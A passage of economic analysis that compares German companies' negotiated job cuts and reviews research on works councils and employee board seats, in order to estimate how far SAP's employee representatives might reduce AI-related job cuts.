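Volkswagen's employees had far more bargaining power than SAP's. Most belong to IG Metall, which has a collective agreement with the company and counted about 100,000 people in the warning strikes of 2 December 2024. In September 2024, Volkswagen had cancelled a job-security agreement dating from 1994. It then demanded a 10% pay cut, and the works council said management wanted to close at least three German plants.

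Volkswagen had published no target for job cuts before its agreement of 20 December 2024, so nobody outside the talks can say how many jobs the negotiations saved. The agreement avoided immediate plant closures and restored the protection against dismissal. In return, the workforce accepted the loss of more than 35,000 jobs, even though it was able to stop production. SAP's employees could not easily organise a strike as large as Volkswagen's.

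In November 2024, thyssenkrupp Steel announced a plan to reduce its workforce by 11,000 posts. The agreement it reached with IG Metall in July 2025 kept that figure, but employees won protection against dismissal and commitments on sites in exchange for lower earnings.

A company can cut jobs in Germany while hiring elsewhere. Commerzbank announced such a plan in February 2025, with 85% of the gross cuts in Germany and new jobs in other places, including its Polish subsidiary, to keep its worldwide headcount at about 36,700. The bank then agreed terms with its employee representatives that relied heavily on early and partial retirement, but it did not lower its target. Its employees did not have to concede as much as Volkswagen's, because the bank was profitable and many of them were close to retirement. SAP is also profitable, but many of its older employees in Germany have already left.

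Siemens is a counterexample from before the present wave of AI. In November 2017 it announced about 6,900 job cuts worldwide, mainly in its power-plant business. After talks with the works council and IG Metall in 2018, it reduced the number of cuts in Germany by about 15%, from 3,400 to 2,900, and kept open a turbine plant in Görlitz that it had planned to close. The same percentage reduction at SAP would save between 340 and 510 German posts in the two scenarios, or 3% to 5% of the worldwide total.

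Siemens had proposed to close a plant in a region with few other large employers, which brought politicians as well as the union into the dispute. SAP's cuts would be spread across software teams and sales offices, and a smaller team in Walldorf is unlikely to cause the same protest. But an office team can shrink by any number of people, whereas a plant often has to either stay open or close, so SAP and its works councils have more room to compromise on the number of jobs cut.

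In all of these examples, the difference between the announced and final figures may misstate the effect of the talks. A company that expects hard bargaining may announce more cuts than it wants so that it can give some up later, and a lower final figure would then overstate what the talks achieved. A company may also consult its employee representatives in private and publish a figure that already includes concessions, so an unchanged figure would understate their influence. If SAP had begun confidential talks before January 2027, its first public figure might already include such concessions.

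### Research on works councils and board seats

Economists have tried to get around this difficulty by comparing many companies with and without employee representation. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews this research and adds a study of reforms in several countries between the 1960s and the 2010s. It concludes that codetermination has no effect or small positive effects on most outcomes for employees and companies. The evidence does not rule out moderate gains in wages, productivity and job stability. Comparing countries before and after reforms showed no effect on the economy as a whole.

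They offer three explanations: the laws give employees little real authority, countries that pass such laws already have a habit of informal consultation, and unions may already do much of what codetermination is meant to do. The first fits SAP well, since its works councils cannot veto the cuts and the shareholders' side has the casting vote on its supervisory board. The third fits less well, because no union negotiates wages at SAP. Works councils could therefore matter more there than at a company with a strong union, though they would have less support in a conflict.

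Research on German works councils cannot easily show whether they reduce dismissals, because employees choose whether to elect one and councils are much more common in large, stable establishments. Such establishments might dismiss fewer people even without a council. Researchers can compare companies of similar size and age, but they cannot observe everything that led employees to elect a council.

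Changes in the law on board seats make better comparisons possible. Until August 1994, new German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, even if they had fewer than 500 employees. A reform then abolished this rule for new companies with fewer than 500 employees, but older ones still had to follow it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies founded shortly before and after the change. It uses companies of another legal form, which the reform did not affect, to account for other differences between the two periods.

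Employee board seats did not raise wages in the older companies. They did not deter investment either, contrary to some economists' fears. These companies had more capital and outsourced less of their work. The finding on outsourcing is relevant to SAP, which could move some work to partners or other countries. But most of the companies were small, and employees held only a third of the board seats, compared with half at SAP.

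Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018) studied boards more like SAP's in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*. They compared what happened to jobs during industry downturns at German companies where employees held half the board seats and at those where they did not. Skilled employees were better protected against layoffs where employees held half the seats, but unskilled manual workers were not.

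The protected employees earned 3.3% less, which Kim and colleagues interpret as the price of insurance. For someone who would otherwise earn €7,000 a month, that is €231. Most of SAP's staff are skilled, so the result suggests that its board could make some difference to the number of cuts. But the companies that must have such boards are larger than the others and differ in other ways too. The study also measured protection in industry downturns, when a company has reason to keep skilled people until demand returns. A profitable software company reorganising itself around AI may regard the lost posts as permanently unnecessary.

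Studies from the Nordic countries found even smaller effects. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad, Nilsson and colleagues, 2020) used Norwegian administrative records to show that employees of companies with worker representatives on the board earned more and had steadier incomes, but this was because such companies were larger and more unionised. Once the economists accounted for size and union membership, representation itself had little or no effect.

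*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) examines a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees a right to representation in companies with at least 150 staff. It compares companies above and below that size before and after the law. Representation had at most small positive effects on job security and pay. Interviews suggested that it mainly helped employees and management share information and cooperate, and did less to strengthen employees' bargaining power. Finnish employees usually got only a minority of seats, often on a management body instead of the board, so the results may understate the effects of equal representation.

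Budde, Dohmen, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Representatives*, followed German establishments around works-council elections and used council members' retirements as a source of change in who sat on the council. They found that having manual workers on the council reduced involuntary departures, and they link this to manual workers placing more emphasis on job security.

SAP has few manual workers, so the finding cannot be applied to it directly. It does suggest that elected members' priorities can affect how many people lose their jobs involuntarily, even where the council's legal rights stay the same. At SAP, the comparable difference may be between representatives who prioritise a ban on dismissals and those who concentrate on severance. However, the study measured involuntary departures, and a council could prevent all of them while SAP still cut the full number of posts through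 voluntary programmes.
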